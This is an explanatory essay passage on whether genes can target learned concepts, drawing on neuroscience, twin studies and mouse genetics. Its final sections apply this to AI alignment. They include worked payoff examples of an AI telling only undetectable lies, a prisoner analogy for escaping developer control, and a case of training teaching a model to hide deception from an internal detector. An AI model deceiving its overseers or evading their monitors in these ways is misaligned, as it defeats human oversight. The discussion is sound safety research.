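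The theory-of-mind regions may still need experience to develop. Richardson, Saxe and Bedny (2023), in *Neural correlates of theory of mind reasoning in congenitally blind children*, scanned 17 blind and 114 sighted children and adolescents as they heard stories about people's thoughts, people's appearance and relationships, or physical events. In sighted children, these regions responded most to thoughts and least to physical events, but the differences were much smaller and not statistically reliable in blind children. In a separate test, blind children correctly answered 70% of questions about other people's minds, compared with 80% for sighted children, but that gap was no longer statistically reliable when the researchers included a few sighted children outside the chosen age range.

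The blind children's brain responses increased more with age, which fits the adult result if other information eventually makes up for missing sight. Language probably supplies much of that information. Richardson and her co-authors cite work on deaf children whose parents did not know sign language when the children were born. These children are late to understand other people's beliefs, and their right temporoparietal junction is late to specialize in thinking about beliefs. In its account of the 2009 experiments, MIT News reported that nobody knew whether genes or experiences such as language organize these regions. The later work on deaf children makes it likely that experience contributes, but it doesn't explain why the regions end up in the same place.

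### Faces known by touch and sound

The cortex's face area is a stricter test, because sighted people learn about faces mainly by looking at them. It lies in the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the temporal lobe. Van den Hurk and colleagues (2017), in *Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex*, played 14 people who had been blind from birth natural sounds connected with faces (a laugh, for example), bodies, scenes and objects. A computer program trained on the blind listeners' patterns of brain activity could identify which category sighted people were looking at. The findings held in the participants born without eyes, who had never perceived light.

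In *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity* (2020), Ratan Murty, Teng and colleagues put 3D-printed faces, hands, chairs and mazes on a turntable inside the scanner so that participants could feel each one. MIT News' *Face-specific brain area responds to faces even in people born blind* reports that in 15 blind participants, faces produced the strongest response where the face area is usually found, at about the level seen in sighted people who touched them. In *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind* (2023), Plaza, Renier and colleagues taught blind people to recognize schematic faces that a device had turned into sounds, and then found a preference for faces in the left face area.

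The touch experiment also tested explanations of why the face area forms where it does. Arcaro and Livingstone's explanation for monkeys relies on the animals looking straight at faces and on the cortex already responding more strongly to curves. The blind participants had never looked at anything, and their face area responded no more strongly to spheres and eggs than to cubes. But the area's connections to the rest of the brain predicted its location. A computer model that learned this relation from sighted people could locate the area in blind people, and one that learned it from blind people could locate the area in sighted people. Genes could plausibly lay down the main connections before birth, and these could then determine which region learns about faces.

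These results seem to conflict with the finding that monkeys that saw no faces developed no face patches. However, blind people have touched their own and other people's faces and heard people talk and laugh, so they aren't deprived of faces in the same way. Discover's *Face Selectivity in the Blind Brain* notes that, for this reason, Ratan Murty and his co-authors don't claim to have proved that the preference is inborn.

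### Why a shared region is not a shared address

In people born blind, the location of the face area can also respond to language. This complicates the idea that genes might make thoughts of people rewarding by connecting that location to a reward circuit, even if the face area is in the same place in everyone. A conference talk, *Visual experience is necessary for dissociating face and language processing*, proposed this response to language based on scans of 12 people who listened to English and foreign speech. *Visual experience is necessary for dissociation of responses to faces versus language* tested 11 blind people with both language and faces they touched. It again found a response to faces, but the same small patches of cortex also responded to language.

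If an inherited connection ran from this location to a circuit that releases reward, it would respond mostly to faces in a sighted person. In a blind person, it would also respond to much of the day's conversation, whatever the topic. Turner's objection is reasonably strong here, although there were few blind participants and the location still responds to faces.

It works less well for the regions involved in thinking about minds, because these do much the same thing in blind and sighted adults. But these regions are large. Richardson and colleagues began with broad search areas based on many adults' brains, and within each one they picked the 80 small cubes of tissue that responded most in that particular child. The 80 cubes take up about two cubic centimetres, which would contain tens of millions of neurons. The researchers found the right cubes by measuring how the child's brain responded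 to stories, but those responses can't guide a nerve fibre that grows before birth.

As with the face area, a connection to the whole region could not distinguish a sister from a rival. Even if two people's patterns of activity matched, their brains might not encode the same information. Bedny and Saxe point out that the areas that respond to object names might store visual shapes in sighted people and tactile shapes in blind people.

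Genes could still use the region as a whole, without singling out any neuron. A bundle of fibres from the temporoparietal junction to the hypothalamus could carry a crude signal that the person is thinking about someone's mind. Turner gave a similar detector less than a 4% chance, but the evidence from blind adults suggests it would be easier to build than he assumed. The signal would not be enough to explain caring, because people also think hard about the minds of their enemies. No experiment described here shows that such a connection exists or produces reward.

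### Raised together

Most people feel little or no sexual interest in their siblings. Genes might cause this by acting on a concept such as "my sister", which a child has to learn. In 1891 the Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed a simpler explanation, that people lose sexual interest in anyone they live with closely from early childhood. Both explanations predict the same result in ordinary families, so the useful cases for telling them apart are unrelated children who grew up together.

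Children on many Israeli kibbutzim (communal settlements) used to live in small groups of the same age. The anthropologist Joseph Shepher examined the records of 2,769 marriages among people raised this way. He found only 14 between members of the same group, and none of those couples had spent all of their first six years together. Nobody had forbidden such marriages, and the children knew they weren't related.

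Marriage records are weak evidence of aversion, though, because men often marry younger women and kibbutz members met many other people during military service. For a 2009 article, Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed 60 people who had grown up on kibbutzim. Few described any aversion to their peers, and many remembered being attracted to some of them. Shor and Simchai argue that the closeness of the group discouraged romance, because a couple would have threatened it. Memories of adolescence are not very reliable decades later, but an aversion as strong as most people feel towards a sibling should have been hard to forget.

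The Taiwanese evidence is better because the couples did marry. In what the anthropologist Arthur Wolf calls minor marriages, a family adopted a young girl and raised her with the son she would later marry. Wolf compared thousands of these marriages with ones in which the bride joined the household as an adult. The minor marriages produced fewer children and ended in divorce more often. Poverty, bad treatment of adopted girls and resentment at having no choice could all have contributed. But the effect was strongest when the girl arrived before about age three, which those explanations don't obviously predict.

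Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides looked for the cues involved in *The architecture of human kin detection* (2007). They asked about 600 people how long they had lived with each sibling, how much they helped that sibling, and how disgusting they found the idea of sex with them. Two cues mattered:

- An older child can see their mother caring for a newborn. For people who had seen this, the number of years they then lived with the younger sibling made little difference.
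- A younger child can't have seen an older sibling as a newborn. For younger children, more years of living together went with more help and more disgust.

Years of living together also predicted these reactions towards step-siblings and adopted siblings, even though people knew that they weren't related. If genes pointed directly to the learned concept of a blood relative, the reactions should follow what a person believes about kinship, but they followed co-residence instead. Self-reports of disgust may partly reflect the social taboo, but the taboo alone doesn't explain why the number of years matters.

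The eye can't detect years of living together the way it detects a looming shadow. A trained link could measure them without the brain having to keep track of time. Suppose that during childhood an inherited circuit sends a signal that means "not a mate", and that each year in someone's company closes one fifth of the gap between the link's current strength and its maximum. After three years together, the link to that person would be at 49% of its maximum, and after ten years at 89%. As in imprinting, the link forms with whichever representation is active. If learning also slows with age, early years would count for more, as Wolf found.

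This is only a sketch, and nobody has identified such a signal in the brain. The learned link would also need protection against unlearning, or an adult who felt attracted to a childhood companion would soon weaken it. The mother cue is harder to explain, because the child must already know who their mother is. It probably depends on two learned links in a row, as in Cannell's account of jealousy: the child becomes attached to the mother, and then seeing her care for a newborn affects how the child responds to that baby.

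### Attraction after reassignment in infancy

Growing up together affects whether two people are attracted to each other. Most people are also attracted mainly to one sex, and we'd like to know whether that depends on how their families raise them. Researchers couldn't assign children to be raised as the other sex, but doctors once did something similar for medical reasons.

Cloacal exstrophy is a rare birth defect in which the organs of the lower abdomen form abnormally. Genetic boys who have it are born with a severely malformed penis or none, although their testes usually work normally before birth. Doctors often removed the testes and advised the parents to raise the child as a girl. In a 2004 study, William Reiner and John Gearhart assessed all 16 genetic males aged 5 to 16 at one clinic. Fourteen had been assigned female soon after birth, and 8 of those 14 declared themselves male during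 the study. All 16 had interests and attitudes that the researchers considered typical of boys.

Reiner and Gearhart included every such patient at the clinic, so they did not select for children whose assignment had gone badly. But they mainly studied identity, and many of the children were too young to say much about attraction. The parents also knew their child's medical history, and some may have treated the child differently because of it.

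In *Sexual Orientation, Controversy, and Science* (2016), Michael Bailey and colleagues found seven published cases of genetic males raised as girls from infancy whose later attractions were known. All seven were attracted mainly to women. If upbringing determined attraction, nearly all should have been attracted to men. Even if each had been equally likely to be attracted to men or women, the chance of all seven being attracted to women would be only 1 in 128.

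That calculation assumes the seven are a fair sample. The best-known person of this kind, David Reimer, lost his penis in a botched circumcision, grew up as a girl and later lived as a man and married a woman. His case became famous because the reassignment failed. A patient who was content to live as a woman and married a man might never have appeared in a journal. Several such unreported patients would weaken the conclusion considerably, but it would take many to restore the idea that upbringing decides the matter.

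### What a preference for women or men requires

These cases suggest that something before or soon after birth influences which sex a person will find attractive. Hormones from the testes are an obvious candidate, since surgeons removed the testes only after these hormones had acted on the developing brain. The cases don't show what the resulting circuit responds to. Reassignment changed what the children learned about themselves, but they still met ordinary men and women and could form the usual concepts of both. We would therefore expect the same seven outcomes whether the circuit pointed directly to the learned concept "woman" or detected cues from voices, bodies, movement or smell.

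Cue detectors are the simpler explanation. Genes could connect them to reward without depending on any learned concept, and could make one set stronger depending on the hormones present before birth. Similarly, mice use scents to help tell males from females. No single human detector would need to be accurate, because a person usually encounters several of the cues together. Learned associations could then extend the attraction to a name, a love letter or a voice on the phone. By puberty, when attraction becomes strong, adolescents already have detailed concepts of men and women that can become linked to the reaction.

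People born blind could help test this explanation. They also fall in love, so visible body shape can't be the only cue. Researchers could ask blind adolescents to rate recorded voices that a computer had shifted towards a typical male or female pitch, and tell them, truthfully or falsely, whether each speaker was a man or a woman. If attraction begins with cue detectors, the ratings should at first follow the sound of the voice, and the label should gain influence only with experience. If the label mattered as much as the voice even to adolescents with almost no romantic experience, the result would be hard to explain with cue detectors.

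## Genetic differences between people and between species

Twin studies try to isolate the effect of genes by comparing pairs of twins who had similar upbringings but share different amounts of DNA. Raising a child as the other sex does the reverse, changing upbringing but not genes. Identical twins have almost exactly the same DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If identical twins agree about politics more closely than fraternal twins do, genes may explain the extra agreement.

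### What heritability measures

Heritability is the proportion of the differences between people in a population that comes from differences in their genes. Suppose researchers ask many pairs of twins how much they value tradition, and the scores correlate at 0.60 for identical twins and 0.40 for fraternal twins. The simplest method assumes that each correlation is the sum of a genetic part, h², and a part due to growing up in the same home, c²:

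identical twins: h² + c² = 0.60

fraternal twins: ½h² + c² = 0.40

Subtracting the second line from the first gives ½h² = 0.20, so the heritability is 0.40 and the shared home accounts for 0.20. The remaining 0.40 comes from experiences the twins did not share and from measurement error.

The 40% figure describes variation within a particular population, not the share of any one person's love of tradition that comes from genes. It changes with the population's circumstances. If genetic differences contribute 4 units of variation and the environment contributes 6, the heritability is 0.4. If homes and schools became so alike that the environment contributed only 1 unit, the heritability would rise to 0.8 without any change in people's genes.

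Like Kosoy's measure, heritability can be close to zero for a trait that depends heavily on genes, if nearly everyone shares it. For example, most people with fewer than two feet lost one or both through accident or illness, so genes explain very little of the variation in how many feet people have. We therefore can't learn much from heritability about why almost everyone loves their family, even if it helps explain why some people are more devoted than others.

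Heritability also doesn't show how genes have their effect. Playing basketball, for instance, is probably heritable, but this may be largely because genes affect height.

### Miller's critique

In 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used evidence about heritability to criticize shard theory, an account of human values that Turner and Pope were developing. According to shard theory, genes supply crude reward circuits, and experience of reward then builds many learned values, or "shards", that each influence decisions in certain situations. Miller considered this too close to the idea that the mind starts as a blank slate.

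Miller cited a 2015 analysis by Tinca Polderman and colleagues, which combined twin studies of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs and found an average heritability of 0.49. Political, religious and moral attitudes are also moderately heritable. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Miller argued that if genes only set up simple rewards before birth, their influence should instead shrink as people gain experience. He added that brain scans show heritable differences throughout the cortex, including in the insulation of its nerve fibres.

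Miller also thought Turner had misunderstood evolution. Genes build a spine without access to an adult spine, so he saw no reason they would need access to an adult brain to build a fear of death. Natural selection keeps the variants that produce useful results, however complicated the process. He thought Turner was treating his own failure to imagine such a process as evidence that none existed.

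The comparison with the spine doesn't answer Turner's argument. A spine forms in the same place in every body, so other tissues can develop around it, whereas the neurons that represent death may differ from person to person. Turner accepts that evolution has made people good at avoiding death, and asks which circuits it used.

He also doubted that Miller's many examples of well-adapted animals could settle the question. He imagined a frog that learns to recognize a deadly undercurrent that has no visible sign. Evolution might be unable to make the frog fear the undercurrent itself, but could make it avoid the kind of water where such currents occur. Biologists would see a well-adapted frog and might never notice that evolution had failed to make it fear the undercurrent.

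### Learning rates, rewards and temperament

Turner had already answered a similar objection about heritability. Mathematical ability is heritable, he pointed out, but evolution is unlikely to have built a circuit for algebra, because our distant ancestors did none. Genes might instead affect how quickly people learn in the brain regions they usually come to use for mathematics, or how the neurons there are first connected. He expected the heritability of biases to have similar explanations. Pope said he would have guessed that genes explain about half the variation in values, and he described shard theory as mostly about how they do so.

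Byrnes added that people may inherit different rewards. He finds it obvious that he doesn't have a separate gene for each of the thousands of things he likes, such as a particular brand of chocolate, the Charles River and his neighbour Dani. Genes that affect taste probably contribute to his liking for the chocolate, and genes that affect his sense of beauty may contribute to his liking for the river.

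This could also explain why heritability sometimes rises with age. Byrnes imagines a woman, Alice, whose inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing but who has a sheltered childhood and never hears any. By adulthood she has met more people and read more, so she has had more chances to find ideas that suit her. Byrnes admits that he doesn't know what sort of reward would make authoritarian ideas appealing. He also thinks that inherited circuits change as the body matures, for example at puberty, so a value that first appears in adolescence can still depend on genes.

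Genetic differences could also influence opinions through temperament. Two people might have the same concept of a stranger, but one startles more easily and takes longer to calm down. After years of meeting strangers, they could hold different opinions about immigration without having inherited any opinion about it.

These replies defeat the argument from heritability alone, because we would expect values to be heritable whether genes supplied direct pointers, better cue detectors, stronger rewards or faster learning. Miller is right, though, that an account with a few crude rewards, identical in everyone, would be too simple. Byrnes largely agrees, since he thinks describing the inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code. But heritability doesn't support his and Turner's accounts either, because they are compatible with almost any level of it.

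### What studies of social attitudes add

In 2014, Peter Hatemi and colleagues combined studies of more than 12,000 pairs of twins in five democracies. They found genetic influence on almost every measure of political ideology, whatever the country or decade. The exception was a question that used the words "left" and "right". People have to learn what those labels mean, which may weaken the link between their genes and their answers. The question may also just be a poor measure.

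An earlier study by Hatemi and colleagues found that the shared home had a large influence on political attitudes between ages 9 and 17. Genetic influence became substantial only in the early twenties, among people who had left their parents' home. At least for teenagers, this contradicts Miller's suggestion that family upbringing has little effect on values. The later rise in genetic influence fits Byrnes's story about Alice, but it would also fit an inherited preference that matures late.

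The estimates depend on assumptions that may be wrong. If people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, some of the identical twins' extra similarity comes from that treatment. If this added 0.10 to their correlation in the example above, the true heritability would be 0.20 instead of 0.40. But people also tend to marry those who share their politics, which can make fraternal twins more alike genetically than the method assumes. If fraternal twins shared 60% of the relevant differences, the same two correlations would fit a heritability of 0.50. We can't determine from the twins' scores alone which correction to make.

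Genome-wide studies avoid some of these assumptions by measuring DNA directly and looking for variants that are more common in people with a given trait. Hatemi's team found no single variant reliably associated with ideology. In 2019, a much larger study of more than a million people by Richard Karlsson Linnér and colleagues found 99 regions of the genome associated with how willing people said they were to take risks. A score combining variants from across the genome predicted only about 1.6% of the differences between people. These many tiny effects look more like small changes to many parts of the brain than a switch for one idea, although many genes could also help build a single circuit.

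These studies have confounds too. Groups with different ancestry may also have different customs, and parents' genes can affect children through the home the parents provide as well as through inheritance. Comparing siblings removes most of both problems, because siblings have the same parents and inherit different variants largely by chance.

Tobias Edwards and colleagues made this kind of comparison in 2024 in over 300 families. Within families, people whose DNA predicted more education or better cognitive test scores tended to be more socially liberal and less authoritarian. The sample was small for genetic research, but the result illustrates Turner's point. A variant that helps someone learn or stay in school could change their view of authority without any inherited circuit that responds to the concept of authority.

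### A gene that changes one motive

One commenter on Turner's post thought it didn't matter whether a circuit was "hardcoded" and proposed a different test. The commenter argued that if a gene's only visible effect was to make its carriers think differently about seeking power, this would show that genes have fine control over an abstract concept, however indirect the mechanism. Pope replied that the mechanism still mattered to him because he wanted to know how genes get around the problem of finding learned concepts.

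The test is useful but can give a false positive. A gene variant common in East Asia slows the removal of a toxic substance the body makes from alcohol. Carriers flush and feel ill after drinking, and on average they drink much less. The variant changes how the body reacts to alcohol, and carriers learn their attitudes to drinking from that reaction. A researcher who used only questionnaires might find that the variant changed attitudes to wine tastings and little else, and wrongly conclude that it acts directly on a learned concept.

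The test can also give a false negative. Most genes have several effects, so even genes that helped build a direct pointer to power would probably affect other things too. Stronger evidence would be a variant that changed how carriers reacted to the thought of power, however they had learned about it, without changing their senses, bodily reactions or general temperament. No known human gene comes close to meeting that standard. The nearest evidence is from animals, in which researchers can measure different parts of a behaviour separately.

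### Nest building in deer mice

Behavioral differences between wild animals need not be genetic. Deer mice on some islands differ greatly in aggression from those on the mainland, but *Behavioral genetics and genomics* reports no heritable difference in offspring reared in the same laboratory. Differences in parental care, however, can be genetic. Male oldfield mice, which are monogamous, build nests and look after their pups about as much as females do. Male deer mice, which belong to a closely related but promiscuous species, do much less.

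Bendesky, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *The genetic basis of parental care evolution in monogamous mice*, first swapped pups between deer mice and oldfield mice. As adults, the swapped mice generally cared for their own pups the way their genetic parents' species does. The exceptions were deer mouse males raised by oldfield parents. They licked and retrieved their pups less than other deer mouse males did, so they had not learned to be better fathers from their foster parents.

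The researchers then crossed the species and bred the hybrids with each other. This shuffled the two genomes, so each of the 769 grandchildren had a different mixture. The researchers compared each animal's DNA with how it treated its own pups and found 12 regions of the genome that affected parental care. Eight had different effects in males and females. Some regions affected several kinds of care, such as huddling, licking and retrieving, while others affected only nest building.

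The region with the strongest effect contained 498 genes. One of them, the gene for the signalling molecule vasopressin, was 2.8 times as active in the hypothalamus of deer mice as in that of oldfield mice. When Bendesky and colleagues put vasopressin into the brains of oldfield parents, the animals built poorer nests, but their other parental behaviour did not change. In house mice, silencing vasopressin neurons in one part of the hypothalamus increased nest building, and activating them reduced it. *Cellular evolution of the hypothalamic preoptic area of behaviorally divergent deer mice* (2025) reports that the two species also have different numbers of vasopressin neurons in the preoptic area, which contains the neurons involved in parenting.

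This effect is very narrow and depends on the situation, since the region had no detectable influence on the same animals' nests before they mated. Even so, it is unlikely to involve a concept. Parents of both species generally treated the other species' pups like their own, so the difference doesn't seem to depend on identifying their offspring or on how the pups look or sound. The simplest explanation is a change in the drive to build, but nobody has ruled out that the mice respond differently to a cue such as cold.

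### A longer burrow

Oldfield mice also dig a long entrance tunnel to their nest, then a second tunnel that stops just below the surface, where they can break out if a snake comes in through the entrance. A person who dug an escape tunnel like this would be thinking about snakes, so this digging seems like a good place to look for an inherited concept.

Weber, Peterson and Hoekstra (2013), in *Discrete genetic modules are responsible for complex burrow evolution in Peromyscus mice*, found that each species dug its usual kind of burrow even without previous experience of digging. They tested this by putting laboratory mice that had never touched sand into large boxes of it. The researchers then mated hybrids with deer mice and tested 272 of the offspring. Three regions of the genome together explained about 15% of the differences in the length of the entrance tunnel. One other region explained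 6% of the differences in whether a mouse dug an escape tunnel.

Weber and colleagues estimated that only about 24% of the variation in length was genetic, so the 15% accounts for more than half of the genetic variation. However, studies of this size tend to overestimate the effects of the regions they find.

A later experiment shows that a burrow's length can be misleading about what a mouse has inherited. In *A single genetic locus lengthens deer mouse burrows via motor pattern evolution*, Harringmeyer, Hu and colleagues (2023) bred deer mice that carried one small piece of oldfield mouse DNA, less than 0.5% of the genome. Mice with one copy dug burrows averaging 13.6 cm, compared with 11.0 cm for siblings without it. The paper attributes the longer burrows to a change in motor pattern rather than an inherited taste for longer tunnels.

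But when the researchers filmed mice digging in a transparent tube, carriers did not start sooner or spend detectably more time digging. Kicking loose sand out behind them with their hind legs made up 7.6% of their digging movements, compared with 4.2% in non-carriers. This difference was only just statistically significant, and the researchers could have missed a small effect on the drive to dig. Even so, carriers most likely differ in how they move, rather than in a concept, a cue or a drive.

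In *Evolution and Genetics of Precocious Burrowing Behavior in Peromyscus Mice* (2017), Metz, Bedford and colleagues also found that a variant linked to longer adult tunnels affects how early young hybrids first dig a burrow. A variant that seems to affect only one trait in adults may therefore affect another at a different age.

The escape tunnel is harder to explain because nobody has connected the genetic region linked to it with a particular movement. A mouse could dig one by following a simple rule, such as digging upwards from the nest and stopping when the soil changes. Researchers could test whether anything like the idea of an exit is involved by blocking the entrance or providing a second way out. A mouse that digs to have an escape route should change its digging in response, while one following a fixed routine should dig the usual tunnel anyway.

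### Williams syndrome

People with Williams syndrome are missing one copy of about 25 neighbouring genes on chromosome 7. They are often unusually friendly and will approach strangers as if they already knew them. Only memory can distinguish strangers from people one has met, so the syndrome might seem to show that genes can alter the response to a learned category.

The deletion clearly fails the isolated-effect test, because it also causes heart problems, learning difficulties and particular trouble with spatial tasks. Many people with the syndrome are also very anxious. But these other effects don't explain the friendliness, so we can still ask what has changed to produce it.

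People with Williams syndrome probably have the concept of a stranger, since they are usually good at recognizing faces and know their own families, but they react to strangers differently. In 2005, Andreas Meyer-Lindenberg and colleagues scanned a small group of people with the syndrome and found that their amygdalas responded less than other people's to threatening faces, but more to threatening scenes without faces. This suggests that they are less sensitive to a social cue rather than generally fearless. A stronger drive for company, or difficulty holding back from approaching people, could also contribute.

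Experiments on mice suggest how such a specific change could have a general cause. In 2019, Boaz Barak and colleagues removed one of the genes in the Williams region, called Gtf2i, from certain neurons in the forebrain. The mice became more sociable and had less myelin, the insulation that helps nerve fibres carry signals quickly. Drugs that improved either the myelin or the conduction of signals brought their social behaviour back towards normal. If the same happens in people, a gene could make someone unusually friendly to strangers by changing how well signals travel through the brain, without any inherited wiring that identifies strangers.

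## What this implies for giving human values to AI

Genes can make an animal friendlier without specifying who its friends will be, and some AI researchers hope developers can do something similar with a machine. They usually have in mind reinforcement learning, in which an AI system tries things, a reward function scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer writes the reward function in advance, much as genes set up the inborn reward circuitry before a brain has learned anything.

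In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes illustrates how much depends on this code. If a program that learns board games gets +1 for winning and −1 for losing, it gets better at winning. If the developer swaps the signs, it becomes just as skilled at losing. But, as with Turner's example of trees, a few lines of code can't check whether a person is better off, though they can check who won a board game.

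### What Turner's three possibilities would mean

If genes can find learned concepts and engineers can copy the method, every human brain contains a solution to the tree problem, and neuroscientists should look for it. If genes can find them but engineers can't copy the method, developers can learn little from people's concern for each other, because it depends on something machines can't have. If genes can't find most learned concepts, people come to love their families without such a method, and machines might come to care about people without it too.

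Trained links don't fit neatly into this choice. By Turner's definition they belong under the third possibility, because no inherited circuit locates the concept. But engineers can copy the way these links form, since a predictor like the ones Byrnes describes is ordinary machine learning, although they lack the inherited signal that trains it.

Turner and Pope draw a hopeful conclusion from the third possibility. If fairly simple rewards and ordinary experience give most people values such as love of family, a developer may not have to define those values or find them in the network. Choosing simple rewards and the right experiences might be enough. Pope also pointed out that people usually keep their morals even when their ideas change a lot, so someone who learns about evolution or quantum physics does not normally stop caring about their friends.

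Humans are evidence that some combination of rewards and experience can produce human values, but they don't show which parts are necessary. Byrnes doubts that the rewards are very simple. The experience is also unusual, because a child spends years much weaker than the adults around it, then lives among people of roughly equal power who can refuse to cooperate or retaliate. *Alignment is social* (2025) argues that the fundamental alignment problem of human societies is getting self-interested people to act in ways that benefit others. If much of people's good behaviour depends on reputation and the threat of punishment, an AI with human rewards and a human upbringing could still behave badly once nobody was able to stop it.

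### Copying some social instincts and leaving out others

Byrnes expects future AI to resemble the brain more than today's language models do. It would keep learning, plan with a model of the world, and get its goals from a reward function. He thinks such a system would be indifferent to whether people live or die if it had the wrong reward function. He complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to get more of it.

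He wants researchers to reverse-engineer human social instincts because, as he puts it in *Reward Function Design*, they seem to prove that some reward functions don't produce ruthless agents. *Social drives 1* (2025) divides the rewards from his proposed social circuit into four kinds:

| | The other person is not thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: their pleasure feels good and their suffering feels bad | Approval reward: it feels good when they like or admire me |
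| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: their suffering feels good | Provocation reward: it feels good to pick a fight with them |

Byrnes would give an AI versions of the first row and leave out the second. But he doesn't think sympathy alone would be safe. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he warns that a powerful AI that only wanted people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. He thinks approval reward counteracts this in people by leading them to take pride in being honest or helpful and to respect what others want, even when ignoring those wishes would make the others happier.

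Sympathy also gives people a reason to avoid noticing suffering. If a friend's pain is unpleasant to think about, people can feel better by helping the friend, but also by looking away or deciding that the friend is fine or doesn't matter. Byrnes thinks people do all of these. He also worries about whom an AI would sympathise with. Human sympathy probably starts from cues such as faces, voices and soft touch, so people can sympathise with a teddy bear but not with a slave. Chicks that become attached to red boxes are an extreme example of the same weakness. An AI will meet many more things that look or sound like people without being people, including other AIs.

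Approval reward has a different problem, which Byrnes presents as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that people are often honest because they can imagine getting caught, but an AI much more capable than people could find lies that nobody would ever discover. If it wanted admiration, it might alter people's brains to get more of it. The optimist replies that some people want to live up to the standards of Jesus or a cartoon character. Nobody can brainwash a cartoon character into approving of them, so this kind of pride doesn't lead to manipulation. The pessimist answers that even pride may need occasional contact with people who could really object, since people sometimes start behaving badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power.

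The optimist's example is good, but it shows only that some people sometimes have such pride. Byrnes currently suggests building an AI that resembles a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", who takes pride in finding the truth out of love for the subject, not because other people admire it. He says many of these ideas are new and need scrutiny. He also thinks the situation he is planning for, in which several groups can soon build very powerful brain-like AI, would probably end in human extinction.

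The neuroscience behind the plan is unfinished as well. In the discussion of *Social drives 2*, Byrnes says that, as far as he knows, scientists have not yet found the groups of neurons he expects to represent "friend" and "enemy". One reader asked how approval reward could explain why people began punishing those who break harmless rules. Approval can keep the practice going once people know that punishing liars makes the punisher look honest, but it doesn't explain how it started. Byrnes replied that it could start with ordinary conflicts, such as two sisters who want different dinners and come to see each other as enemies for the evening. He admitted that he had not worked out how the brain switches from seeing someone as a friend to seeing them as an enemy.

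### Why punishing bad behaviour may not be enough

Developers could avoid much of this neuroscience by rewarding an AI for good behaviour and penalising it for bad behaviour. Byrnes argues against relying on this in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on the system's visible behaviour or the state of the world, and he objects that a penalty for lying then really penalises getting caught.

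Suppose honesty earns 0, an undetected lie earns 1, and a detected lie earns −5. If checkers catch 90% of lies, the average lie earns 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 1 = −4.4, so a system that can't predict which lies they will catch should learn to be honest. A system that can predict this does better by telling only the lies that will go undetected, each of which earns 1. Raising the penalty from 5 to 50 doesn't change the reward for those lies. Better checking makes undetected lies rarer, but it doesn't give the system an aversion to telling them.

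One possible remedy is to offer an AI a fake chance to escape its developers' control, penalise it for trying, and hope that it stops wanting to escape. Byrnes compares this to repeatedly catching and punishing a prisoner who tries to escape. If a riot later leaves the prison open and unguarded, the prisoner will still leave, because punishment taught him which attempts fail and did not make him dislike freedom. The comparison is inexact, because a prisoner already wants to be free, whereas training helps to create whatever an AI wants. If developers caught nearly every violation while the system was still too simple to predict their checks, it might acquire a lasting dislike of violations. Byrnes thinks that some violations would always go undetected and that training would gradually favour those.

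He admits that his argument isn't conclusive, because reinforcement learning often fails to find the strategy that earns the most reward. The calculation above therefore shows what training encourages, but some systems may not learn it.

Human social rewards seem to work differently. A person may realise an hour after a confusing remark that it was a compliment, and feel pleased then, although nothing outside their head has changed. The reward depends on a belief through a trained link, which is why the question of how genes reach learned concepts matters to Byrnes's plan. A reward that could respond to an AI's intention to deceive could take effect before anyone caught the lie. But one commenter pointed out that an AI could also learn to get round an imperfect reward of this kind, and Byrnes agreed that his pessimistic argument applies to at least some such rewards.

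### Systems that learn concepts before they get rewards

The comparison between genes and developers is weaker for language models. They learn to predict huge amounts of human writing before developers train them with rewards. When the reward training starts, the models already have concepts of honesty, family and death, learned from the writing of people who cared about these things.

Developers can therefore use those concepts to write the reward. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* noted that developers can state principles in ordinary language and have another language model judge how well each answer follows them. Its judgement becomes the reward. Genes can't encode an instruction like "be kind to your sister" in this way, because a newborn's brain wouldn't understand it. The timing problem at the centre of Turner's argument thus largely disappears for today's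 language models.

A model can have a concept of honesty without wanting to be honest, since even a skilled liar needs to understand honesty well. The judging model usually sees only the other model's answers, so Byrnes's objection to rewards that depend on outward behaviour still applies. He has argued that training on human writing limits the danger, because models pick up much of their good behaviour from it along with their abilities, and that further reinforcement learning could dilute this influence. In July 2026, he argued in a post that language models' abilities still come mostly from imitation. If that changes, he expects his argument about scheming to apply to them as well.

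Developers can also look for a concept inside a trained model. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic separated the internal activity of one of the company's language models into millions of patterns. One pattern became active when the model processed pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge or text about it, in English or other languages. When the researchers strengthened this pattern, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

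The researchers found this concept after training by checking what activated it, even though nobody had specified in advance where it would form. They could then intervene on it directly, which is very close to what Turner says genes can't do. However, a bridge is an easy concept to check, because anyone can tell whether a picture shows it. A pattern that seems to represent deception might respond only to stories about deception, or miss some of the ways the model itself deceives people.

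### Letting the reward read the system's thoughts

Once developers find a pattern inside a model that represents deception, they could penalise the model whenever that pattern becomes active. Many safety researchers think this is a mistake. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), also by Byrnes, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz, who warn that such training can teach a model to hide its thoughts from the detector.

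Suppose an honest answer earns a reward of 1 and a flattering lie earns 1.5, minus 1 if the detector flags it. If the detector flags 90% of lies, lying earns 0.6 on average, which is less than honesty earns. But if the model comes to represent deception slightly differently, so that the detector flags only 40% of lies, lying earns 1.1 on average and beats honesty. Training may then favour the changed representation, and the developers would lose a tool they could have used to check the model.

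Byrnes agrees that doing this straightforwardly to a language model is almost certainly a bad idea. He thinks brains avoid the most obvious version of the problem because they update beliefs and desires separately. Reward changes what a person wants, while the cortex learns concepts by predicting what will happen. So a person who feels bad whenever a friend suffers is under no direct pressure to form a concept of suffering that doesn't trigger the feeling. In a language model, the same training can change both the model's concepts and its choices.

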